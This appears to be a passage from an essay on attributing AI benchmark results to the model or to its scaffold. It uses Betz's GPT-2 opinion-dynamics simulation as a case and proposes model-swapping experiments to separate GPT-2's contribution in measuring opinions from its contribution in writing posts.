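The result improves by 30 points from the weak model with a bare prompt to the strong model with the full scaffold. There is no single correct way to divide these points between the model and the scaffold. Swapping the model first adds 10 points, and the scaffold then adds 20. Introducing the scaffold first adds nothing, and swapping the model then adds 30. Averaging the two orders gives the model 20 points and the scaffold 10, but it hides the most informative finding in the table, that the scaffold helps only a model that can use it. It is therefore fair to credit the strong model with the ability and to regard the scaffold as a condition for showing it.

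If the weak model had also reached 80% with the full scaffold, we would attribute the result to the scaffold. This would be clearest if the weak model were a program that only counted words.

### Swapping the parts of Betz's simulation

Betz carried out half of this test. He varied the scaffold but always used GPT-2, so the network's abilities can't explain the large differences in results, for example between the narrow and creative sampling settings. However, Betz measured whether opinions converged. To credit the network with a cognitive capacity, we would have to measure whether each change of opinion was a sensible reaction to the posts.

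The other half, keeping the scaffold and replacing GPT-2, is more complicated because the simulation uses GPT-2 in two ways. GPT-2 writes new posts, and its probabilities determine the agents' opinions. Under the confirmation bias rule, those probabilities also help select posts. A researcher should replace GPT-2 in one role at a time.

The measuring job is easier to test, since an opinion depends only on the eight posts and their order. A researcher could save the lists from a debate and, without rerunning it, measure them again with a smaller GPT-2, a current model and a program that counts verdicts. Different models start from different leanings, so the researcher should compare changes in opinion rather than absolute values. If the counting program's results rose and fell with GPT-2's on nearly every list, GPT-2 would have added little to the measurement beyond counting. Lists with reversed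 reasons would show whether the current model did any better.

In debates between listening agents, people had written all the posts on Kialo. Coherent posts are therefore not evidence of GPT-2's ability, just as good chess moves are not evidence of a man's skill if he copied them from grandmasters. To test whether a model can write such posts, another model could write them while GPT-2 continued to do the measuring. Readers who didn't know which model had written a post could then judge whether it answered or developed an earlier one.

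Such swaps have to be fair to each model. Betz wrote his prompts for a network that simply continues text, and a model trained to follow instructions may respond oddly to "I'd just add the following thought:". Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best. The researcher could therefore adapt the prompts to each model but keep the same rules for dropping and copying posts.

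Agent 8's change of mind shows how credit might be divided between GPT-2 and the rest of the simulation. The copying rule and chance determined most of the agent's list, and GPT-2 wrote the post about vendettas. GPT-2's probabilities and Betz's formula alone then turned the list into an opinion. Any claim that GPT-2 responded to the reasons on the list depends on this step.
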